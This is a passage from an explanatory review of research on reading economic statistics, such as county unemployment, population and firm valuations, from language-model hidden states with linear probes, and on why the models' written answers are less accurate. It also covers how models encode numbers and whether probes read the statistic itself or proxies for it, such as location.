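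Adding the hidden states lowered the mean absolute error in all five datasets. The reduction on US counties averaged 14 per cent. For example, if the estimate for Kern were 5.7 per cent without hidden states and 6.0 with them (both figures are invented), the error would fall from 2.1 points to 1.8, a reduction of about 14 per cent. The gain is modest, but the method without hidden states already uses the other statistics.

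Some of the improvement may come from geography. Random deletion does not hold out whole states, and the original table has no column for the state, so a few components that identify California would let the method use known values from other California counties to fill in a missing one. Adding a column of state names might produce part of the same improvement, but Buckmann and colleagues don't report that comparison. Random deletion is also an easy case. Fan (2026) notes in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* that real data are rarely missing completely at random.

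### From 51 states to 3,142 counties

Statistical offices publish many figures for states or provinces but not for the smaller areas inside them. Estimating values for the smaller areas from values for the larger ones is called super-resolution. Buckmann and colleagues used the usual prompts and trained a probe on values for the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, then applied the same weights to the model's hidden states for 3,142 counties. They did the same in Germany, going from 38 government districts to 401 districts, and in the EU, going from 244 larger regions to 1,165 smaller ones.

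The probe beat the text output on most variables. The researchers also tried a naive method that gives every county the value of its state. This method did well on many German variables but was the worst of the three on the US data. A German government district has only about 11 districts on average, whereas a US state has about 62 counties, so using one value for a whole state misses more variation.

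The probe failed notably on population. Its ranking was worse than a random one because it tended to place smaller areas above larger ones. Buckmann and colleagues do not explain why.

Scale may explain some of the error, but not all of it. Even the least populous state has more than half a million inhabitants, while many counties have fewer than 10,000, so the probe has to extrapolate far beyond its training data. But estimates that are all much too high can still be in the right order. Prompts about states may also produce systematically different hidden states from prompts about counties. *Joint Utilization of Geospatial and census proxies for Autoencoder-Assisted Downscaling (JUGAAD)* (2026) lists a similar mismatch among the limitations of a model of socioeconomic conditions in India, which learns from districts and then estimates small hexagonal cells. However, a systematic difference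 in hidden states would affect every variable, and the probe estimated most of them well.

What sets population apart is that it is a total. Suppose that a county's unemployment rate is roughly *b* + **w**·**h**. A state's rate is a weighted average of its counties' rates, so it equals *b* + **w**·**h̄**, where **h̄** is the same weighted average of the counties' hidden states. If the hidden state for "Alabama" is close to that average, the same weights work for states and counties alike. For population they do not, because a state's population is its number of counties *n* multiplied by their mean population *m*. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers used for population in their main tests,

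log(state population) = log *n* + log *m*

A probe trained on U.S. states therefore gives positive weight to features associated with having many counties. But if two states have the same population, the one with more counties has fewer people per county on average. Texas has about 29 million people and Delaware about one million, yet each of Delaware's three counties has more people than most of the 254 counties in Texas. Since every county prompt also names the state, features of Texas will be present in the hidden states for its counties and could raise the population estimates for all of them.

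Training the probe on each state's mean county population instead of its total would test this explanation. Methods designed for totals avoid the problem by dividing a known sum. *Puffin* (2026) estimates the populations of 8.0 million US census blocks from the totals of 83,774 census tracts, and its simplest baseline splits each tract's total equally among its blocks. Population is also difficult to estimate from other kinds of embeddings. *Geospatial foundation-model embeddings improve population estimation unevenly across space and scale* (2026) tested a geospatial model's embeddings of places in Brazil, Nigeria and the United States, and they improved estimates more in some places and at some scales than others.

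### Asking a language model to fill the gaps

A researcher can also paste part of the table into a prompt and ask the model to complete it, without using hidden states. Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, using five models on 20 public datasets, most of them medical, and nine synthetic ones. Each prompt held 40 rows and ten columns. They compared the results with classical methods, including multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), which cycles through the columns as described in step 4.

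They also varied why values were missing. Values can be missing completely at random, or "at random" in the technical sense that the gaps depend only on things the table records. Fan's example of the second is a survey in which men withhold their weight more often than women, whatever they weigh. If heavier people withhold it more often, the values are missing not at random, and the known weights are a misleading guide to the unknown ones.

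On the public datasets, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best overall. With 20 per cent of values missing completely at random, their errors, as a share of each column's range, were 0.185 and 0.188. The best classical method, missForest, had an error of 0.242, and MICE had 0.292. On synthetic data, whose columns have no real-world meaning, MICE did better than both models, with an error of 0.169 compared with 0.208 for Gemini and 0.225 for Claude. When synthetic values were missing not at random, all the methods did about equally badly.

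The models' advantage therefore depends on prior knowledge of the subject or the dataset itself. Mangussi and colleagues chose the public datasets by asking Gemini to suggest some, reasoning that these were likely to be in its training data. Several, such as the iris flower measurements, have been online for decades, and a model may have memorized the deleted cells. Memorization can't be the only factor, because the classical methods outperformed the models in every setting on the equally familiar Wisconsin breast cancer data. Mangussi and colleagues attribute this to the table's width, which forced them to split it over nine prompts.

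In a harder test, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) deleted half the answers to survey questions, had six open models fill them in, and checked whether a regression on the completed data gave the right coefficient and an accurate margin of error (*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*). The best set-up used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with 100 answers from similar respondents in the prompt. Its typical error in the coefficient differed from that of a standard version of MICE by no more than 0.004. But when values were missing "at random" in the technical sense, its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the reference coefficient only 88 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for MICE. A run took about 15 minutes on high-end graphics processors, while the statistical methods took between one and seven seconds on ordinary machines.

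Holtdirk and colleagues also found that accurate guesses do not guarantee good imputations. A tree-based version of MICE was best or nearly best at predicting the individual answers, but its intervals contained the reference coefficient only 73 to 85 per cent of the time. Buckmann and colleagues, who used the same software package for their random forests, measured only the error in the filled cells, so their 14 per cent improvement does not show that analyses of the completed table would be sound. Estimates that are each as close as possible to the truth tend to be too close to the average, so a table filled with them understates how much counties differ.

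A usable measure of uncertainty would help here, but the model's stated confidence does not provide one. According to *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), stated confidence does not track the loss of information as more of the context is removed, whereas repeated answers to the same question vary more, as they should.

### Firm valuations from news headlines

The Bank's probe explained only about 2 per cent of the variance in firms' price-to-book ratios, which compare a company's stock market value with the value in its accounts. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) predicts these ratios much better by giving a similar model text about the firms. The study ran Dow Jones headlines through the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, averaged the last-layer hidden states over each headline, and then averaged the results over up to six years of headlines per firm. A ridge regression on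 these averages explained 30.9 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of price-to-book among firms held out of the training data.

He also used a more demanding baseline than the Bank's imputation test did, with five financial characteristics, such as asset growth and profitability, and indicators for 49 industries. This baseline explained 25.3 per cent of the variation. The figure rose to 54.4 per cent when he added the hidden states, split into the kinds of events reported about a firm and a component specific to the firm. For price-to-earnings ratios, it rose from 13.7 to 20.0 per cent.

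The headlines supply much of this information, but the model's weights probably contribute too, because each headline names the firm and Llama 2 was trained on text about many of these firms. He compared Llama 2 with RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model. The kinds of events explained about the same share of price-to-book variation with either model, 23.9 and 23.6 per cent. The firm-specific component explained 29.0 per cent with Llama 2 but only 17.3 per cent with RoBERTa. Llama 2 may extract more from the same headlines, or it may add information about the companies from its training.

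Two further tests bear on the same question, though they concern stock returns rather than valuations. In the first, He swapped or removed the firm's name in earnings headlines, which moved forecasts based on Llama 2 by about 0.75 standard deviations. Multiplying or dividing the reported earnings by ten moved them by only about 0.15 standard deviations. In the second, Llama 2's advantage over RoBERTa in the component built from a firm's earlier news largely disappeared by September 2022, when Llama 2's training data end. He calculates that this pattern could arise from Llama 2 having memorized later events during training.

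## Why is the written answer worse, and is the comparison fair?

Buckmann and colleagues measured the gap between the probe's estimates and Llama's written figures in detail, but said little about its causes. The model may write the same round figure for many different places. Training that discourages it from inventing facts may have made it worse at guessing. Some information in the hidden states may be lost before the model writes its answer. The comparison may also be unfair, since the probe learns from thousands of true values while the model answers without seeing any.

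### The same round figure for many places

When Buckmann and colleagues plotted the model's written figures against the true ones for several county variables, the written figures clustered on a few values for every variable except population. The model typically gave several different values within a state, so it was not just writing one figure per state. The probe's estimates did not cluster this way.

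If the model writes the same figure for two counties, its answers don't show which is higher, so clustering must reduce the accuracy of the text output somewhat. In a rank correlation the loss is usually small. Suppose five counties have true rates of 3.1, 3.4, 4.0, 5.2 and 6.8 per cent and the model writes 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5 and 5. Tied answers share the average of the ranks they occupy, so the answers have ranks 2, 2, 2, 4.5 and 4.5, against true ranks of 1 to 5. The products of the paired deviations from the mean rank of 3 sum to 7.5, and the squared deviations sum to 10 for the true ranks and 7.5 for the answers. The Spearman correlation is therefore 7.5/√(10 × 7.5), or 0.87. If the model doubled every answer, the ranks would stay the same and so would the correlation.

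More generally, suppose a model sorts a large number of places into *k* groups of equal size, in the right order, and writes one figure per group. This loses only the variation in rank within groups, which is 1/*k*² of the total, and leaves a correlation of √(1 − 1/*k*²). That is 0.87 for two groups, 0.94 for three and 0.98 for five. The correlation is lower if the groups are unequal. If there are two groups and one contains a share *p* of the places, it is √(3*p*(1 − *p*)), or 0.52 when *p* is 90 per cent.

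The written figures for business establishments have a correlation of 0.03. If the model had used only two different figures and given the higher one to the counties with more establishments, the correlation would be that low only if all but one of the 3,142 counties had the same figure. So the model must have put counties in the wrong order, unless it wrote the same number for almost every county, as it did for German hospital beds. A consistent error of scale can't explain the result either. Repeated figures could matter more for delinquent mortgages, where the correlation is 0.41, but one of two correctly ordered figures would still have to cover about 94 per cent of counties to lower the correlation that far.

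Inconsistent errors of scale, however, do change the order. The written figures for firms' total assets have a Spearman correlation of 0.81 but a Pearson correlation of only 0.48, even on a logarithmic scale, while the probe scores 0.94 and 0.92. Market capitalisation shows the same pattern. This would be expected if some firms' figures were off by a factor of a thousand because of a mistake by the model or by the program that extracts numbers from its sentences. Errors in units may therefore explain part of why the written answers are worse than the probe's on company accounts.

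### Training that discourages guessing

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and avoid false statements. Buckmann and colleagues think it plausible that this further training made the models less inclined or less able to make educated guesses, but they did not test the idea. All their Llama and Phi models had received such training. An obvious test would be to give the same prompts to the version of Llama 3 8B that Meta released without it.

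Refusal can't be the main reason the written answers are worse, because with the unfinished-sentence prompt the model gave a figure for nearly every county and firm on all 18 variables. If the extra training did harm, it made the guesses less accurate.

### Other prompts and longer reasoning

The researchers also tried three other ways of asking. In separate tests, they phrased the request as a question and told the model to give its best estimate if it did not know the answer, showed it five randomly chosen questions with their answers, and told it to think carefully first (chain-of-thought prompting). On average, none produced better rankings than the unfinished sentence.

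They also produced fewer answers. With the question prompt, the model gave a debt-to-equity ratio for only 79 per cent of firms, and with the five examples it gave a mortgage delinquency rate for only 20 per cent of counties. The question prompt is the most relevant to the guessing hypothesis because it explicitly invites a guess. If reluctance to guess were the main obstacle, this prompt should have helped, although one sentence may not undo the effects of extensive training.

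Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering. Buckmann and colleagues compared one such model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with Qwen 2.5 32B, the general-purpose model on which it is based, using 500 places or firms per variable. When asked about delinquent mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, QwQ gave the national rate as 3 to 4 per cent in one passage and 1.8 per cent in another. It also mentioned the after-effects of Hurricane Sandy and inferred that a county with economic difficulties should be a little above its state's average.

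QwQ wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, against eight for Qwen 2.5, without a consistent gain in accuracy. According to the introduction of the Bank's paper, QwQ gave better answers than Qwen 2.5, but the detailed results support this only for some variables. QwQ did much better on the three county variables where Qwen 2.5's rankings were worst. Scores on variables chosen for a bad first result are likely to improve somewhat anyway, but such a large improvement suggests that the model could reach some of the missing information by writing out intermediate steps. A probe on Qwen 2.5 was still more accurate than both models' written answers on most variables. QwQ is an early reasoning model, so these results don't show how well newer ones would do.

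### What true values give the probe

The comparison may be unfair because only the probe was trained for the task. The probe was trained on the true values, so it could learn the typical level of the statistic, how widely it varies, and which of the 4,096 activations rise and fall with it. The model had to produce its answer from the prompt alone.

Spearman correlation removes the probe's advantage of knowing the level and spread of the values, but not its advantage of knowing which activations matter, which is probably larger. A hidden state might represent many facts about a county, such as its industries and its distance from a large city, but contain no estimate of its mortgage delinquency rate. A probe trained on true values from other counties would learn how to combine those facts into a good ranking. The model would have to work out the combination by itself within a single prompt.

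Some of the Bank's results weaken the objection. The probe still led by 5 points with only 25 true values. The transfer method gained 7.2 points without any true values for the target statistic, though it did use true values for other statistics. But a result from Li and colleagues supports the objection. They fitted one regression to a language model's written ratings of cities and another to its hidden states, so both methods used true values, and the two did about equally well.

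Giving the model five solved examples in the prompt is a weak version of the same remedy. Five examples contain far less information than 25, let alone 2,500, and the model has to use them without any change to its weights. Fitting a regression to the single written figure for each place would help even less, because a straight-line adjustment can only keep the ranking or reverse it. That would have fixed the reversed burglary ranking but little else.

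### The same training for probe and text

Yuchi, Du and Eisner ran a fairer comparison on a simpler task. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (February 2026), they asked models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, for example 5.7 × 10² or 580. The models could compare two numbers in the same notation without error. With mixed notation, seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

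Yuchi and colleagues trained a linear classifier, the probe, on the hidden state at the end of the question, using 8,000 labelled pairs. It identified the larger number in 94 to 99 per cent of 1,600 new pairs. They then fine-tuned each language model on the same 8,000 pairs and tested its written answers again. They also fine-tuned a version with the probe's classification error added, at a weight of 0.02, to the quantity that fine-tuning minimises. This pushes the model towards hidden states from which a linear classifier can identify the larger number.

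| Model | Written, before fine-tuning (%) | Probe (%) | Written, after fine-tuning (%) | Written, with probe error added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
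| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

On average, the probe started 39 points ahead of the written answers, but its lead fell to 5 points once both had been trained on the same pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the closest relative of the Bank's main model, the written answers were then slightly more accurate than the probe. Adding the probe's error raised the average to 95 per cent, though it made Llama 3.1 a little worse.

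Part of the original gap came from the prompt, which contained one solved example. Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as that example's correct answer. When the researchers swapped the example's two numbers, Llama 2's choices swapped too. Adding more examples, with the correct answer alternating between first and second place, improved every model, but the gains levelled off at around five examples. Even then, the small models were close to chance when the two numbers being compared differed by less than about 7 per cent.

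The results are also relevant to the guessing hypothesis. Some of the widest gaps between probe and written answer were in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, which are base models and have not had the second stage of training. At least on this task, a large gap can therefore arise without any training against false statements.

In the Bank's comparison, then, a probe's lead over untrained answers is weak evidence of how much the model could be taught to write. Most of that lead may come from the true values, which only the probe received. The probe found the right comparison in hidden states that fine-tuning had not changed, and the models could already compare numbers in a single notation. Fine-tuning therefore probably connected an existing ability to the written answer.

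This result may not fully carry over to economic statistics. In the numerals task, the prompt contains both numbers, and the answer follows from them. To give a county's delinquency rate, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, and fine-tuning could teach it the same correlations that a probe learns from the labels. The fine-tuned models in *GeoLLM* suggest that training would help with economic statistics too, but without the same experiment on the Bank's data, we can't tell how much of the probe's 18-point average lead would remain.

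### How hidden states encode numbers

The probe tends to get rankings right and exact figures wrong, possibly because of how models encode numbers, though researchers disagree about the form of this encoding. Zhu, Dai and Sui (*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, 2024) used linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number in the prompt. The estimates correlated well with the true values but rarely matched them exactly. Yuchi and colleagues used this approach on Mistral 7B and got a median error of about 2.3 per cent on artificial prompts and about 19 per cent on numbers in scientific papers. A single linear probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation predicted both accurately. A probe trained only on decimals did much worse on scientific notation, which the researchers attributed to the single kind of data it was trained on.

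The rival account is that models encode numbers as waves. In such a code, a number *x* appears as pairs of values

cos(2π*x*/*T*) and sin(2π*x*/*T*)

for several periods *T*. Each pair marks a position on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every *T* steps. With *T* = 10, the numbers 37 and 47 have the same position, at 252 degrees, because they end in the same digit. With *T* = 100, they lie at about 133 and 169 degrees. Several hands together identify the number exactly.

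*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the starting vectors for the integers from 0 to 999, using linear, logarithmic, binary and wave-based probes. Each probe was evaluated on integers left out of its training data. The wave-based probe was the most accurate and recovered almost every number in nearly all the models. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose number vectors hardly follow a wave pattern, although the model rarely makes a mistake in addition. The probes scored zero on shuffled vectors, as they should.

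Starting vectors reveal little about what happens later in the model. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to hidden states from ordinary sentences about topics like medicine and cooking. Wave-based probes recovered the number more than 80 per cent of the time at most layers, and the first and last layers were generally the hardest to read.

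Kadlčík and colleagues, who regard their results as contradicting the linear account, partly measure something different from the studies that support it. A linear probe succeeds if its prediction is close to the right size, whereas the wave-based probe must produce the exact integer. Slow waves follow a number's approximate size, and fast waves determine its last digits, which hardly affect the error of a probe that predicts a logarithm. Kadlčík and colleagues themselves cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found a helix-shaped code that combines one straight component with several circular ones.

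Other studies complicate the picture further:

- AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for the direction in which the hidden states for different numbers vary most. In several models the numbers lay along it in nearly the right order, with the large ones squeezed together roughly as on a logarithmic scale. In Llama 3.1 8B the order was poor, with a Spearman correlation of 0.41. When the researchers instead used the true numbers to choose the direction, it rose to 0.93, but the squeezing was weaker. A probe that learns from true values can thus miss how unevenly a model spaces numbers.
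- Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models how similar pairs of numbers are. The answers depended on numerical distance but also on how many digits one would have to change, so that 331 resembled 231 more than its size warrants. They found traces of both kinds of similarity in Llama's hidden states.
- *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes did poorly on three-digit arithmetic, while other kinds of probe recovered the model's output well from the deeper layers.

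The Bank's probe is linear, so it is well suited to detecting broad differences in size but not exact digits. Its close but inexact estimates of population are consistent with this. But nobody has shown that the hidden state at "was" contains the coming unemployment rate in a wave code. If it does, a linear probe underestimates what the hidden state contains.

### From the hidden state to the written digits

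The remaining explanation is that the model computes something useful and then fails to write it. Arithmetic provides some evidence. In one test by Štefánik and colleagues, a model answered only 5.9 per cent of division problems correctly, but when it was wrong, a probe on at least one layer recovered the correct result 94.4 per cent of the time. That figure overstates how well the probes work, because they were trained on correct results and a success at any layer counted. The model did much better on multiplication, and when it was wrong there, the probes recovered the correct result 26.3 per cent of the time.

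Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the written answer may be worse because some information forms only in later layers, too late for the remaining layers to use. Across their seven models, written answers were more accurate where probes on the first three layers did better. The explanation is speculative because it is based on a correlation across seven models.

Buckmann and colleagues found that, in the Bank's data, probes on the last layer also beat the written answers on average, so the information is still present at the end of the model. After that layer, a single linear step turns Llama's 4,096 numbers into scores for about 128,000 tokens. This step need not lose any information, since it produces far more numbers than it takes in. The large loss comes when the program picks one token and discards the other scores.

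A small example shows how this could produce the clustering. Suppose the model gives county A a 90 per cent chance of "3.5" and a 10 per cent chance of "5", and county B chances of 60 and 40 per cent. The most probable answer, which the model writes, is 3.5 for both counties. The averages weighted by probability are 3.65 and 4.1, so the full set of probabilities still distinguishes the counties.

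Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, showed that hidden states contain such a spread of answers. They asked Llama 2 7B to continue series of numbers and drew 100 continuations of each. They then trained small neural networks to predict the mean, median and spread of those continuations from the hidden states before the model generated the first digit. The fairness objection doesn't apply because the targets were the model's own answers.

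For series between −1 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.006 for predicting either the mean or the median, and 0.015 for predicting the answer the model gives when it always takes the most probable token. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that this answer is harder to predict because it is partly a by-product of writing one token at a time. Whether the same thing happens with county statistics is an open question, which someone could test by drawing many answers for each county and ranking the counties by their average answers.

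*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) suggests another reason why some information stays unwritten. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part of a hidden state that a model can put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the hidden state that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later. They then split the hidden-state pattern for a concept, such as a sport or a country, into a part made of a few of these directions and a remainder.

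The part made of these directions accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, but it largely determined what the model reported. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item and name it, swapping this part for another item's put the new item among the model's five most probable answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder at the same strength did so in 5 per cent.

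A ridge regression draws on the whole hidden state, including the parts that the model cannot easily report. This could explain how a probe finds information about a county that does not influence the written figure. But Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude models and concepts that fit into a single token, whereas a rate like 3.1 per cent takes several. Numbers can also enter the reportable part. While Claude silently counted a line of 40 characters, "forty" appeared there, along with near misses such as 39 and 41. Testing whether the idea applies to economic statistics would require splitting Llama's hidden states in the same way and fitting the Bank's probe to each part.

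## Does the probe read the statistic itself or things that go with it?

A probe can rank counties by income even if nothing in their hidden states represents income. Suppose a probe detects only whether a county is both rural and in the South. It learns from the training counties the average income of those counties and of all the others, then predicts one of those two averages for each new county. The table shows this for six invented counties.

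| County | Type | True income per head ($) | Estimate ($) | True rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rural South | 34,000 | 37,000 | 1 | 2 |
| B | Rural South | 37,000 | 37,000 | 2 | 2 |
| C | Other | 39,000 | 49,000 | 3 | 5 |
| D | Rural South | 40,000 | 37,000 | 4 | 2 |
| E | Other | 48,000 | 49,000 | 5 | 5 |
| F | Other | 60,000 | 49,000 | 6 | 5 |

A single yes-or-no fact gives a Spearman correlation of 0.68. The Bank's probe reached 0.73 on personal income per head in US counties. Six tidy counties make the method look better than it is, but a real hidden state probably contains many such facts, and a probe can add them together.

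Being rural and Southern is a proxy here. It correlates with the statistic, so a probe can succeed by reading it even if the model does not represent the statistic itself. Holding out whole states does not remove this proxy, because the correlation holds across state lines.

Someone filling gaps in a table may not care whether the probe reads the statistic itself or things that go with it, as long as the correlation holds in the counties they need. The difference matters for unusual places, since a probe that relied on location would give a rich county in the rural South a low estimate like its neighbours'. It also matters for any claim about what the language model contains.

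### Economic figures from word vectors

Years before today's language models existed, researchers recovered economic figures from word vectors learned from text. A static word embedding such as word2vec gives each word or name one fixed vector. Training adjusts the vectors to help predict which words occur near each other, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) took word2vec vectors for 260 countries, learned from a news corpus of about 100 billion tokens. They trained logistic regressions on these vectors to predict hundreds of facts about each country, which they took from a public database.

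They tested the regressions on countries left out of the training data. For each attribute, they recorded the median distance between a test country's predicted and true ranks, as a share of the list's length, so lower scores are better. The table compares some of these scores with the scores from predicting the average value for every country.

| Attribute | Average value | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
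| GDP per head | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Fertility rate | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| International calling code | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Life expectancy | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Total GDP | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Population | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Numeric ISO country code | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Gupta and colleagues explain these results by how people write about countries. Words like "rich" and "broadband" appear more often near "Luxembourg" than near "India", so the vectors reflect GDP per head. Total GDP depends heavily on a country's size, which has less effect on what people write about the country.

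Calling codes are a clear example of a statistic that a probe can predict through a proxy. Codes that begin with 2 belong to African countries, those with 3 to southern and eastern Europe, and those with 4 to western and northern Europe, so a vector that reflects location is enough to predict them. The score of 0.12 is therefore presumably not evidence that the vector for Italy contains the number 39. Numeric ISO codes run in roughly alphabetical order and have little to do with anything else about a country. Predicting them from the vectors was less accurate than guessing the average code every time.

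A static vector summarises all the contexts in which a name occurs. Gupta and colleagues point out that it therefore can't easily hold a fact of the form "the value of this property for this country is 724", even if the corpus contains it. Yet the vectors ranked countries by GDP per head quite well, so a representation doesn't need to be able to store individual figures to rank places by an economic statistic.

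### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

Buckmann and colleagues built in particular on *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama 2 the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures. They fitted ridge probes to the hidden state at the last token of each name to predict the latitude and longitude of the places and the year of death of the people. On names not used to train the probes, R² for coordinates rose from 0.88 with the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.91 with the 70-billion one, and R² for year of death rose from 0.79 to 0.84. Small neural networks used as probes did hardly better than the linear ones.

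The two researchers asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or coherent representations of the real world. They took their results as evidence for coherent representations, and suggested that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model".

They also described the proxy problem in their own data. Suppose that the hidden state has a separate direction **v** for each country, which is active only for places in that country. A probe could then use the weights

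**w** = *a*₁**v**₁ + *a*₂**v**₂ + … + *a*ₙ**v**ₙ

where *a*₁ is the average latitude of the first country, and so on. It would place every town at the middle of its country. The hidden state would contain only country membership, and the probe would have learned the latitudes from its labels. The same formula covers economic statistics if the directions stand for "rural South", "college town" or "oil county" and each *a* is the typical income of that kind of place.

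To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data, then used the probe to locate places in that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location. Random guesses would give an average error of 0.5. For Llama 2 70B, the error averaged 0.07 when the training data included other places in the same country and 0.16 when it included none. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction relative to the rest of the world but at the wrong position.

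The researchers call this weak evidence that the model represents location. A country left out of training still shares broader features with its neighbours, such as belonging to West Africa or the Andes, and a probe can use those. They accept that a hierarchy of such features could produce their result.

### The same test with static vectors

Gurnee and Tegmark knew that word embeddings carry geographic information, but regarded the earlier studies as limited to a few hundred well-known cities. They did not test static word embeddings on their own data. Barenholtz (2026) did so in *World Properties without World Models*, using the same places, historical figures and training-test split.

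He used two kinds of static vector. One is the average of the vectors for the words in a name, ignoring their order. The other comes from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, based on the words around links to that article and on the articles it is linked with. Unlike word vectors, these entity vectors distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. For comparison, he fitted probes to hidden states from Llama 2 7B and from Pythia 2.8B, a smaller open model.

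The averaged word vectors explained about half of the variation in the full data, with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. The next table covers only the places and people that have an entity vector, and these are somewhat easier for every method. The within-country correlation measures how well the estimates order places in the same country.

| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation, latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death |
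|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
| fastText word vectors, averaged | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 2.8B hidden states | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 7B hidden states | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates and can't be told apart from Llama on year of death. But the language models have much lower median errors on coordinates. Half of Llama's estimates are within about 760 kilometres of the true location, compared with about 2,450 for the entity vectors. Much of this difference does not show in R² because R² depends mostly on the largest errors.

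Barenholtz also looked for the words that a probe on static vectors could be using. The vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for western place names are closer to those for words associated with American universities. None of these words specifies a longitude, but their similarity to a place name correlates with the place's longitude. The names may also help the probe more directly. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, about a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

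#### How much of the accuracy is knowing the country

Barenholtz calculated how well a place's true country alone predicts its coordinates. Giving every place the average coordinates of its country produces an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the probes achieved. Nearly all the variation in the data lies between countries, so an R² of 0.89 can come almost entirely from sorting places into countries. For historical figures, the century alone gives an R² that rounds to 1.00.

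All the probes did poorly within countries. When Barenholtz replaced Llama's estimates with their average for each country, removing all the probe's predictions about differences within countries, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

However, one of his further tests suggests that the hidden states contain more detail than this probe used. He subtracted from Llama's hidden states everything a linear model could predict from country membership, then trained a new probe on what was left. R² over the whole world fell to about zero, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had probably relied on differences between countries because those account for most of the squared error. When he also removed what the static word vectors could predict, the correlations were still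 0.46 and 0.39, so most of this finer information was absent from those vectors.

His hardest test left out entire continents. Every probe then did worse than guessing the average location of the omitted places. R² was between −0.94 and −0.22 for the word vectors and the two language models. For the entity vectors, it was −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. Longitude is hard to predict here because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, but Llama also failed on latitude, with an R² of −0.22.

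This is consistent with the single-country test. A probe trained without any places in Peru is still trained on places in Ecuador and Bolivia, and can put Peru near them. When all of the Americas are left out, the probe needs a relation between hidden states and coordinates that holds across the whole globe, and the test showed no such relation. The language models did slightly better than static vectors at predicting time. When whole periods were left out, R² was 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, and below zero for every static vector tested.

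#### What static vectors can and cannot settle

Barenholtz argues that a probe's accuracy on held-out names cannot alone show whether it reads a representation of the world or associations between words. He does not claim that language models lack an internal model of the world. Llama's advantage might come from richer word associations or from something of a different kind, and he says his comparisons can't fully separate the two.

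He gives several reasons for caution. The entity vectors start with the correct identity of each place, which Llama has to work out from the name. They were also learned from Wikipedia, on which the list of places is based. The largest language model he tested has 7 billion parameters, while the strongest claims concern much larger ones. Averaging word vectors, however, ignores word order, so the method probably understates how much information word associations can provide. Finally, comparing inputs to a probe does not show whether the language model uses the information.

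### Rising prices and rising numbers of birds

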